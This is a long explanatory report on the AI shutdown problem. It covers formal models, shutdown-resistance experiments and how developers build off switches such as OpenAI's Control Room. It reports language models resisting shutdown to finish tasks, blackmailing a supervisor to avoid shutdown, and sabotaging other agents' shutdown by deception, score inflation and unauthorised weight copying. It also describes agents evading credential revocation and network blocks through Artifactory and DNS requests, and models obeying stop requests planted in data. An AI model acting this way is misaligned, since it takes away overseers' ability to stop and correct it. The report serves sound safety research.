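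In his example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either +2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows which it will be and can tell the AI what to do. But in 10% of cases the AI's code contains a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it scores the bad outcome as +54. Whatever the person tells it, a faulty AI concludes that the risky action is worth at least 2, so it takes that action and ignores an order to shut down. The AI is faulty and the risky action bad in 5% of cases, at a cost of 50 each time, or 2.5 on average. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the expected result would be

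0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it takes the risky one. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the AI works properly and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty AI that can find a route around the place where the button works will take it, which makes the expected result negative again.

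A sign error is an extreme example, but Carey expects similar problems if the AI starts with wrong beliefs or cannot tell two different actions apart. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the idea by proving that simple reward-maximising agents are not corrigible in a broad class of problems. In these problems, shutdown brings no reward, tampering with the reward system permanently raises the reward, and the AI's reward function scores some catastrophes as good.

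I think Carey's point is the most damaging to the off-switch game, because people want an off switch for cases where something else has gone wrong. A switch that works only if the AI's values contain no serious mistakes can't protect people from those mistakes. Carey proposes a small, separate module that detects shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. Engineers could check this module much more thoroughly than they could check everything the AI has learned, but the AI would still need to have no incentive to remove it.

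### An AI that knows more than its operator

The original game also gives the person all the information that the AI has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that an AI can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its goals.

In their example, someone wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

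| Her computer | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the best she can do is refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

They do better if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. She still refuses if her computer runs version 1.0 and agrees if it runs version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4. The whole improvement comes from running code for version 1.0 on a version 1.0 computer. When the AI always asked, she refused that code along with the code that would crash her computer, because she could not tell them apart.

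An AI can defer less when the person knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks if the person knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, the AI asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the AI less information, or letting it send a limited number of messages, can also make it defer less.

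If the AI can tell the person everything it knows, it can always defer without any loss, because the person then has all the information. This would be easy with the operating systems but much harder with an AI that has read a million documents, because no person could absorb them all.

Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that bypasses a person only when this benefits her may still be a concern, because the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about. She may, for example, want to be asked. They don't know how often cases like theirs occur in practice, but their examples show that a person can't restore deference simply by learning more.

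### Making the AI indifferent

Designers could remove the AI's reason to disable its off switch, rather than give it a reason to keep the switch. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, does this by compensating the AI for being shut down. If the AI expects to score 10 by carrying on, its programmers arrange for it to score 10 if they shut it down, so it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown.

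Soares and colleagues analysed this approach in 2015. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the approach can at best produce an AI that is indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Such an AI has no reason to interfere with the switch, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one, and repairing it is one of the criteria for corrigibility.

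Indifference is also fragile. Carey considers an AI that can either go to the button or avoid it. Once it reaches the button, it scores the same whether it carries on or shuts down. If avoiding the button lowers its score by 0.01, the AI lets people shut it down. If avoiding the button raises its score by 0.01, perhaps because the AI can use the button's computing resources for something else, it avoids the button. Designers could try to keep the AI exactly indifferent between all these options, but then its goals would not determine what it did. They could let a person break every tie, but the AI would have to ask about so many decisions that there would be little point in letting it act by itself.

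Designers also cannot fix the problem by offering a large reward for shutdown, because the AI would then shut down even when it is working properly, and the person would get nothing useful from it.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the related problem of how to keep an AI in training from learning to avoid interruptions. They call a system safely interruptible if it does not learn this.

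A hypothetical warehouse robot receives a reward of 6 for stacking shelves indoors or 10 for loading trucks outside. Staff interrupt half of its outdoor trips because a truck is moving, and it receives no reward for those trips. A learning algorithm that averages the rewards received gives the outdoor job a value of 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody stops it.

Another common algorithm, Q-learning, values each step by the best action the robot could take next, even if someone forces it to do something else. On uninterrupted trips, the robot learns that loading a truck earns 10, so it keeps going outside despite the interruptions. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that such algorithms behave as if they will always be free to take the best action, so they in effect ignore the possibility that people will change their software.

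The robot must sometimes finish its trips to learn what they are worth, so Orseau and Armstrong limit how often people may interrupt it. Their result also covers only what a system learns from past interruptions. A system that can plan ahead and understands what the button does could still work out that avoiding interruption would help it achieve its goals, even if it had never been interrupted.

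### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's theorems help explain why so many designs fail. In the situations he studies, an agent can prevent someone from pressing the shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. He makes some ordinary assumptions about rational choice, for instance that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. He also assumes that the agent cares about the results of its actions but not about whether it has tampered with the button.

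Under these assumptions, an agent will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. Only an agent with no preference between the two will leave the button alone.

Ordinary indifference can't, in general, ensure that an agent leaves its off switch alone. Suppose an agent that collects coins is indifferent between shutting down now and staying on to collect 10 coins. Since it prefers 11 coins to 10, it must also prefer staying on to collect 11 coins over shutting down. It would therefore interfere with the switch whenever it expected to find an extra coin.

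Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between certain options even when one of them improves slightly. Similarly, a person who can't decide between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains will probably still be undecided if the seaside hotel adds a free breakfast. Thornley would have the agent prefer more coins to fewer only when comparing runs of the same length. Since shutdown changes the length of a run, the agent would have no preference about whether it was shut down.

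Thornley and colleagues have tried to train agents to behave this way. They reduce an agent's reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can in each run. In small grid worlds, agents learned to do both.

Choosing the length of its runs at random makes an agent somewhat less useful, because it will end some of them before the work is done. Thorstad argues that methods developed for the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that researchers need better evidence of the danger to decide whether that loss is justified. Collecting a few coins in a grid world is also very different from running a company's accounts, where it may not be obvious what counts as a run or how long one lasts.

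Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's assumptions have to hold. His dog likes to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. An AI might likewise prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. This would solve part of the problem, but the AI may also learn to avoid being asked, as a dog may learn to stay out of earshot. To prevent that, the AI would need to object to interfering with requests, which means giving up Thornley's assumption that it does not care about tampering.

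Other researchers have combined these ideas with the off-switch game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers people who can't always compare their options, perhaps because they have several aims. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI helps a person. It argues that a safe AI needs both uncertainty about what people want and incomplete preferences.

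### An AI whose goal is to be shut down

Russell wrote that an AI would try to preserve itself given "more or less any definite objective". Some researchers want to make use of the exceptions. In 2016 Jarryd Martin and colleagues described an agent that shuts down as soon as it can, because its rewards are always negative until shutdown and zero afterwards. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful.

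Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson developed the idea further in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025). In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer proposed a way to get useful work out of such a system. The AI's main goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to help people. It runs inside two sandboxes, one within the other, with a shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak so that an AI with a dangerous ability can use that ability to get out and press the button. An AI without such abilities can't reach the button, so it pursues its secondary goal of helping people.

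For example, the designers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down if it visits. If the AI found a way to use the internet freely, it could achieve its main goal before doing anything else there. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

He acknowledges several dangers. An AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world. It might first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stayed off, or spend a long time changing the world to improve its chances. If it could manipulate people but not escape the inner sandbox, it might use them to reach the button in ways nobody intended. People might also come to depend on an AI that worked well for years, then lose it when it found a way out.

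Some of the risks come from the developers. If an AI shut itself down, they might simply strengthen the inner sandbox and start it again, repeating this until the AI was strong enough to break out of both. Conitzer sets out what someone would have to assume to prove the design safe:

- every dangerous ability appears only after an ability that is enough to escape the inner sandbox
- developers test an AI at that intermediate stage before building a stronger one
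- the AI then presses the button immediately
- the developers stop building stronger AIs when it does.

He calls these assumptions "rather strong", and the last may be the hardest to rely on while companies compete. He recommends the design only as an addition to other safeguards.

It also conflicts with Thornley's requirement that an AI should not try to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad leaves that requirement out because it might be good for an AI to encourage its own shutdown if it would otherwise cause a catastrophe. They disagree partly about which mistake is worse. An AI that shuts down too readily wastes people's money and may fail when they need it, whereas one that resists may be impossible to stop.

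### What carries over to language models

The theory describes agents that choose whichever action best serves their goal. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, obviously works that way. Developers also can't give a language model a goal by writing a formula, as they can with the coin collector. The proofs therefore don't show what any current model will do, although some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments.

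The instrumental argument may still apply in a weaker form, even if the model doesn't reason about survival. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. If interrupted runs earn nothing and the model can avoid being interrupted, training will tend to reinforce whatever it does to avoid it, as in the warehouse robot example. Developers could reduce this problem by leaving interrupted runs out of the training data, or by rewarding models for stopping when asked. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and knowing when to stop, which suggests that such training choices matter in practice.

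The off-switch game is harder to apply. *The Veto Variable* points out that an AI would need well-calibrated uncertainty about what people want and would have to treat their decisions as good evidence of it. A language model can easily write that it is unsure, but this doesn't show that uncertainty affects what it does next. A developer would have to test whether the model stops and asks more often when it is more likely to be wrong.

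Shutdown-seeking AI has a similar problem. Conitzer warns that a prompt only partly determines a language model's output. If a model has learned in training to complete every objective it receives, and is given shutdown as its main goal and a useful task as its secondary goal, it might delay shutdown until it has finished the task. It might make major changes to the world in the meantime.

Researchers have begun training language models to have incomplete preferences. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing how models respond to shutdown, cites April 2026 work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that extends Thornley's training method from simple agents to language models. If this training works, it would have an advantage over the off-switch game, because the model would not need to doubt its own judgement to leave the switch alone.

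Carey's separate module is the easiest of these ideas to apply because it does not depend on what the model has learned. The software that runs the invoice agent can end the agent's session without any input from the model. The agent's preferences matter only if it can act on them, for example because it has permission to change that software or start new sessions elsewhere.

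## What have shutdown experiments found?

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down while they still had work to do. The models had access to the software that would shut them down. The researchers asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command whenever they were ready for the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it went on to answer more problems.

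According to Thorstad, the three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when they told the model that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

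Thorstad is not surprised by the high initial rates, because the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He adds that the task could not cause significant harm, and that one of the thirteen models accounts for most of the resistance that remained after the instruction. These are good reasons not to treat the study as evidence about catastrophes. Operators should still worry about the high initial rates, since people who set up an agent to do a job may not think to mention shutdown.

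### Would clearer instructions be enough?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation. The researchers built a similar experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. In their version, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so it would lose its work if it was shut down after the third problem. They ran each variant 1,000 times.

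| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the problems, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same priority, but the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

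The 7% looks worse than it is because DeepMind counted anything except running the command immediately as a failure, including attempts to submit the answers early or save them. Palisade counted only successful resistance, so the two studies' rates are not comparable. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in tests of about 500 runs each.

When Gemini ignored the advance warning, it always wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least avoid losing its progress. It also often wrote about a possible trick. It questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the failed runs with the original instructions and in 89% of those with the warning, although fewer runs failed with the warning.

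The DeepMind researchers conclude that the model was unsure which of two instructions mattered more. They see a risk of accidents, but little evidence that the model valued its own survival. They do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even a perfect score does not rule out occasional resistance, because a model that resisted 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of complying in all 1,000 runs.

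Palisade published its answer while DeepMind was preparing its post. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. These reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. When DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings in its own experiment, they worked less well than DeepMind's. The two groups' results are therefore largely consistent, but they disagree about what the results mean.

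In the comments on the post, one reader argued that the models had done exactly what the instrumental argument predicts, and complied only because they currently give more weight to explicit instructions. The reader doubted that developers could keep listing every harmful shortcut in a prompt, and expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the researchers replied that blocking a shutdown because it would stop the current task is different from having learned a general tendency to stay on during training. The first is enough to explain the results, and the experiment cannot show whether the second exists.

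The distinction matters for predicting what a model will do when it has no task to protect, but much less for stopping an agent mid-task. Whoever wanted to stop the agent would also have needed to choose the right wording before the task started.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's best-known experiment on this subject, also from 2025, gave Claude Opus 4 fictional emails from which the model could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

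Anthropic's researchers tested what 16 models from several developers would do if they could pursue their goals or avoid shutdown only through misconduct. According to Lawfare, each model worked as an email agent for a simulated company, with a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing. It had access to the company's email archive and tools for sending messages and running commands. The most powerful models tried to commit crimes in a very high share of cases, at least when they had reason to believe that ethical alternatives would fail.

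The experiment shows that these models could find a way to resist a threat and use it without anyone suggesting it. It provides little evidence about how often this would happen in a real office, where an agent usually has other options and the archive doesn't contain one threat and one secret about the same person. It is also hard to tell whether a model was protecting itself or its goal, since it couldn't promote American manufacturing after being shut down.

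### Agents that protect other agents

Developers increasingly use one AI to supervise another, but this would help with shutdown only if the supervising AI actually stopped the other when needed. In spring 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported a tendency they called peer preservation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models that used deception, data theft and sabotage to prevent people from turning other models off. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists models inflating the other model's scores, interfering with the shutdown mechanism and copying weights without authorisation, often without any explicit incentive.

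Critics quickly questioned the name. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), what looks like loyalty may be statistical mimicry of how people treat each other. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought it more robust to say that "models are just doing weird things" and to try to understand them better. His caution about motives is sensible, but a model that inflates scores is a bad supervisor whatever the cause.

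A larger study, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, followed on 23 September 2026. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, tested 17 models to see whether agents would interfere with another agent's shutdown. Financial Express reports sabotage in 38.3% of runs with several agents and 8.4% of control runs.

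The researchers told the agents only to explore their environment so that, unlike in Palisade's experiment, sabotage could not be a way of completing a task. They then changed one feature of the situation at a time. The table combines the results from Financial Express and etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026).

| Change to the situation | Effect on sabotage |
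|---|---|
| Shutdown is harder to reverse | More |
| More agents take part | More |
| Instructions explicitly forbid interference | Less, but some remains |
| The agent facing shutdown is a stranger | Less |
| The environment presents shutdown as routine | Much less |
| The agents have an unrelated task | Almost none |
| The task itself sets off the shutdown | More again |

The drop in sabotage when agents had an unrelated task is reassuring for most businesses, since a deployed agent normally has a job. An agent with invoices to check would probably ignore another agent's shutdown. The last row is less reassuring, because a company that makes shutting down agents part of other agents' work may bring back the conditions in which sabotage was common. According to etailment, the main practical risk is delegating shutdown or monitoring to agents in this way.

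The reason idle agents interfere at all is less clear. Hagendorff discussed the agents' language in an interview published in October, and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) reports that it was emotional and included talk of "murder". Financial Express stresses that the experiment took place in a controlled environment and does not show that an AI could defeat a properly designed shutdown mechanism. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher Hagendorff*, Hagendorff thinks efforts to align AI with human aims have been extremely successful, except with groups of agents that set and pursue their own goals.

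### Stopping an agent in the middle of ordinary work

All these experiments use situations that researchers wrote to provoke resistance. *ShutdownMod*, co-written by Thornley, instead tests how models respond when a stop request arrives during ordinary programming work. The researchers take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off partway through, add a request to stop, and let the model they are testing respond as if the work were its own.

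They used 50 recordings from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems in real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 of tasks on a computer's command line, and SWE-chat of developers' conversations with coding agents. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of

7 × 3 × 50 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests.

The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to notices that there was an emergency, that the task had been cancelled or that the budget of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) had almost run out. Because an attacker could forge a stop request, the researchers gave each model a way to check the sender's digital signature. The model could then stop, ask for a delay or refuse. It failed the test if it asked for a delay, refused or kept working.

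The seven models failed in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in no more than 0.3% of tests from any source. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, had the worst result, failing in 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests. The seven do not include the newer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

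The results on Terminal-Bench were very different without the signature check. The researchers ran 300 of these tests per model. They also hid 32 stop requests per model in files and other data the model read while working, which it was supposed to ignore.

| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request, with signature check | The same, without the check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
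| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A high failure rate need not mean that a model resists its operator. Fable 5 failed to stop for nearly a quarter of the requests it could not check, but it complied every time it could check and obeyed only one planted request. Gemini obeyed most genuine requests but also most planted ones, so anyone who could put text in front of it could probably halt its work. Training a model to obey every request to stop would therefore make it easier to sabotage.

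In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the request's signature and found it genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because its finished work was "unsubmitted". Another time, it treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to apply its fix quickly before the tokens ran out, though the warning included an instruction to stop at once.

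Most models that failed on the two sets of benchmark tasks just issued the next command rather than openly refusing to stop. A company that searched its logs for open refusals would miss most of these failures.

### What explains the resistance?

Researchers have four main explanations, and each fits some of the evidence.

**Task completion** is the best-supported explanation for shutdown resistance in models working alone. Gemini wrote that it wanted to finish its maths problems, and accepted shutdown as soon as it had submitted them. On SWE-bench, shutdown failures rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% at the end, when more of the work was complete, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. In *ShutdownMod*, 12% to 26% of the failures across the three sources came with a statement that the task took priority. Task completion can't explain the sabotage by Hagendorff's idle agents.

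**Confusing instructions** explain why small changes in wording had large effects on Gemini, o3 and GPT-5. A related problem is doubt about who sent a request, which models gave as the reason for 38.6% of failures on Terminal-Bench, more than any other reason. Most of those cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check to resolve the doubt. But Grok 4 still resisted shutdown in 67% of runs after Palisade had explained what should happen if shutdown and the task conflicted, and sabotage between agents continued despite an explicit ban. Confusion is an unlikely cause in those cases because the instructions were fairly plain.

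**Role-play** is a plausible explanation because language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. When a prompt resembles such a story, a model may continue it. This fits the talk of murder and the large drop in sabotage when shutdown looked routine. Gemini's suggestion that it might be in a puzzle is also a kind of role-play, with the model as a contestant. But role-play doesn't seem to explain why a coding agent silently runs its next command after a request to stop.

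**Learned self-preservation** would mean training has given a model a lasting tendency to keep itself running, whatever its current task. The strongest evidence against it is that Gemini, o3 and o4-mini always complied, even when DeepMind threatened to wipe and replace them. The multi-agent study gives it some indirect support, because sabotage increased when shutdown was harder to reverse. However, an agent that protects its partner isn't preserving itself. Role-play would also be expected to produce the same increase, because people write more emotionally about death than about a temporary absence.

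The four explanations predict different results in experiments that researchers could run on the same model.

| Explanation | Useful experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Shutdown first saves and submits the model's work | Resistance disappears |
| Confused instructions | A verified request states that stopping comes before the task | Resistance disappears |
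| Role-play | The same shutdown appears once as a drama and once as maintenance | Only the drama provokes resistance |
| Learned self-preservation | A lone model with no task receives a routine notice of permanent shutdown | Resistance continues |

A model may have more than one of these tendencies, so the experiments would have to vary the conditions together as well as one at a time. Researchers could also schedule the shutdown for after the task and let the model avoid it only by giving up points on the task. If the model did so, its reason could not be that it wanted to complete the task.

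Tests on finished models may still not reveal how training affects resistance to shutdown. *ShutdownMod* gives models goals only through their instructions, and it suggests repeating the tests on models deliberately trained to have bad goals. Researchers could also train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for stopping on request and giving the other no reward for interrupted work. If the copies then differed in how much they resisted shutdown, that would show that training had created the resistance.

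A model's written reasoning helps distinguish the explanations, but it is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour. On SWE-bench, 52.1% of the failures had no stated reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. According to Deutschlandfunk, Hagendorff warns that models are beginning to move away from reasoning in readable English. If they do, researchers will have to rely on controlled comparisons.

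For now, task completion and confusion are enough to explain most of the results for single models. The sabotage between agents needs another explanation, and role-play fits somewhat better than self-preservation. This is only moderately reassuring for operators, because a role-playing agent can still sabotage a shutdown script.

### From laboratory rates to deployed systems

The 38.3% rate depends on what the agents are doing, how many there are and how the shutdown looks to them. The researchers chose those conditions, so the rate is not the chance that a company's agents will sabotage a shutdown. Even in *ShutdownMod*, Qwen's failure rate varied widely with the request. It failed in 6.1% of the SWE-chat tests overall but in 18.2% of those with a plain request to stop.

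A low rate can still matter to a company that runs many agents. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.3% rate on Terminal-Bench, an average of three out of 1,000 agents would carry on after being ordered to stop. If the failures were independent, the chance that all 1,000 would stop is about 5%. Repeating the order would help if the failures were random, but an agent that carried on to submit its work might well do so again.

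Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. To check how obvious its tests were, *ShutdownMod* had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to a set of transcripts from real use. If Sol and Fable 5 were complying only because they had spotted a test, they should fail more often in the more realistic SWE-chat conversations, but neither failed there at all. This is only modest evidence that their good behaviour is genuine, because the three sources also differ in other ways and the judges may notice different clues from the models being tested.

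The biggest gap is that *ShutdownMod* tests only what happens after a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The researchers also blocked every command the models proposed, and counted a reply agreeing to stop as success without checking that any program had ended. Their results therefore measure whether a model agrees to stop when asked, which does not guarantee that the agent and its subagents have stopped.

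## How is an off switch built for a system its developer runs?

If a developer holds a model's weights and controls the hardware, its staff can cut off the model's computation from outside, so it matters much less whether the model agrees to stop. This is the easiest case for an off switch because staff can reach every machine that runs the model, though they still have to decide how much to stop.

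### Six levels of stopping

Suppose staff want to stop an agent that is sending out customers' private files. They could act at any of six levels, listed from narrowest to widest. Apart from OpenAI's 35 seconds, the times are rough estimates for a company that has prepared well.

| What staff stop | How fast it works | What it leaves in place | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job or session | Seconds (up to 35 for OpenAI's research jobs) | Programs the agent has already started | Very little |
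| The agent's credentials and tools | Seconds to hours, depending on how long old credentials stay valid | The model, and any route that needs no credentials | Other programs that share the credentials |
| Users' access | Minutes | Jobs that users have already started | The work of everyone who loses access |
| All inference on one model | Minutes, if one command reaches every site | Customers' own software and the developer's other models | Every product that relies on the model |
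| Network links | Seconds, once staff change the settings | The model and its tools inside the isolated network | Everything else that uses those links |
| Power | Almost at once for machines on that circuit | Other sites, and the weights on disk | Everything else in the room or building |

Stopping one job disrupts the least, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI describes an internal test in which staff told a model to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. The model instead followed the test's public instructions and submitted its code on GitHub, a site where developers share software. Ending the session afterwards would not have withdrawn the submission.

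Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital passes that let an agent use other systems. Many of those systems accept a pass until it expires, without checking with whoever issued it. If a pass lasts an hour, an agent may be able to use it for up to an hour after staff revoke it.

Revoking credentials also doesn't block routes that require none. On 8 July 2026, a few days before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials for Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, and tightened access to it. OpenAI's timeline of the incident shows that agents regained internet access the same day by making Artifactory send requests on their behalf. One agent also used requests that needed no login to create folders for messages there.

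Withdrawing users' access gives a developer time to investigate without deleting or retraining the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI added tests and monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

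When a developer stops all inference on a model, every customer loses access at once, but the customers' own software keeps running. Some customers set up their agents to switch to another company's model when the usual one doesn't respond. Those agents would then continue the same task, with the same credentials, on a model the first developer cannot stop.

Cutting the network keeps a model from reaching the outside world, as long as the cut is complete. In September a model in training at OpenAI exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to communicate with an outside chatbot through DNS requests, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A DNS request contains text chosen by the sender, and the answer can contain text too, so a model can still exchange messages with outside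 systems if its network blocks web pages but allows DNS requests.

Staff who know which job is at fault can start with the narrowest level. If they don't know, it is safer to stop more than necessary and restore things one at a time, because the agent can keep working while they search for it.

### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a switch for the narrowest level. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks all research jobs that use a model's output, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can stop any of them.

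The system connects three things. One is the job's code, which researchers write and run. Another is the inference engine, the software and chips that run the model. The last is the Control Room service, which keeps a record of which jobs may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job. Its code registers with Control Room and links the job to an approved safety case.
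2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The code attaches this identifier to every request for output from a model.
4. Before fulfilling a request, the inference engine checks that Control Room still authorises the job.
5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The engine refuses the job's later requests, so the model produces no more output for it.

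If a job uses several models, the same stop applies to all of them.

OpenAI put the stop command in the inference engines rather than in each job's code. Researchers in many teams write the job code and change it often, and Raj explains that OpenAI considers it unsuitable for critical safety protections. The inference engines have fewer and more uniform routes through their software, so engineers have much less to check. The stop is also harder for an agent to evade there, because an agent that rewrote its own job's code would still need the engine to produce its next step.

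Another model watches each frontier model during training and, depending on the risk, can raise an alert or pause the job without waiting for a person, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Control Room therefore makes possible the fully autonomous shutdowns that OpenAI wants in severe cases, though the company still has to decide which alarms are reliable enough to trigger one.

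### Why it takes up to 35 seconds

OpenAI says it takes at most 35 seconds from when Control Room receives an order until the job can make no further progress. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports the company's explanation that a caching layer, a temporary store of recent answers, handles the large volume of authorisation requests. An engine that has just received permission for a job can reuse that permission for a short time instead of checking with the central service again.

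A hypothetical example shows why this is attractive. Suppose 10,000 jobs each send ten requests a second. Checking every one centrally would mean 100,000 checks a second. If each permission lasted 30 seconds, and each job used one engine, there would be only

10,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 333 checks a second.

However, an engine may keep using a permission after someone has stopped the job. The delay ranges from almost nothing, if the stop order arrives just before a renewal, to nearly the whole period, if it arrives just after one. If the whole 35 seconds came from waiting for permissions to expire, the average delay for an order at a random moment would be 17.5 seconds.

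OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. One way would be to send every stop order straight to the engines, so that they can stop before a permission expires. But a message can get lost or arrive late, so it would be wise to keep the expiry times as a backup.

How much damage could a job do in 35 seconds? Take a hypothetical group of 700 agents that each act every five seconds. They could take

700 × 35 ÷ 5 = 4,900

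more actions after the order. That is a lot if a single action can delete a database. But the agents would probably have done far more before anyone gave the order. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Under the rule described earlier, staff have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false before they must pause the activity.

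| Stage | Time taken | Actions by the 700 hypothetical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert | 15 minutes | 126,000 |
| Staff investigate | Up to 30 minutes | 252,000 |
| Control Room stops the job | Up to 35 seconds | 4,900 |

Removing Control Room's delay would prevent only about 1% of these actions. Cutting the time staff take to decide from 30 minutes to ten would prevent 168,000 of them, or 44%.

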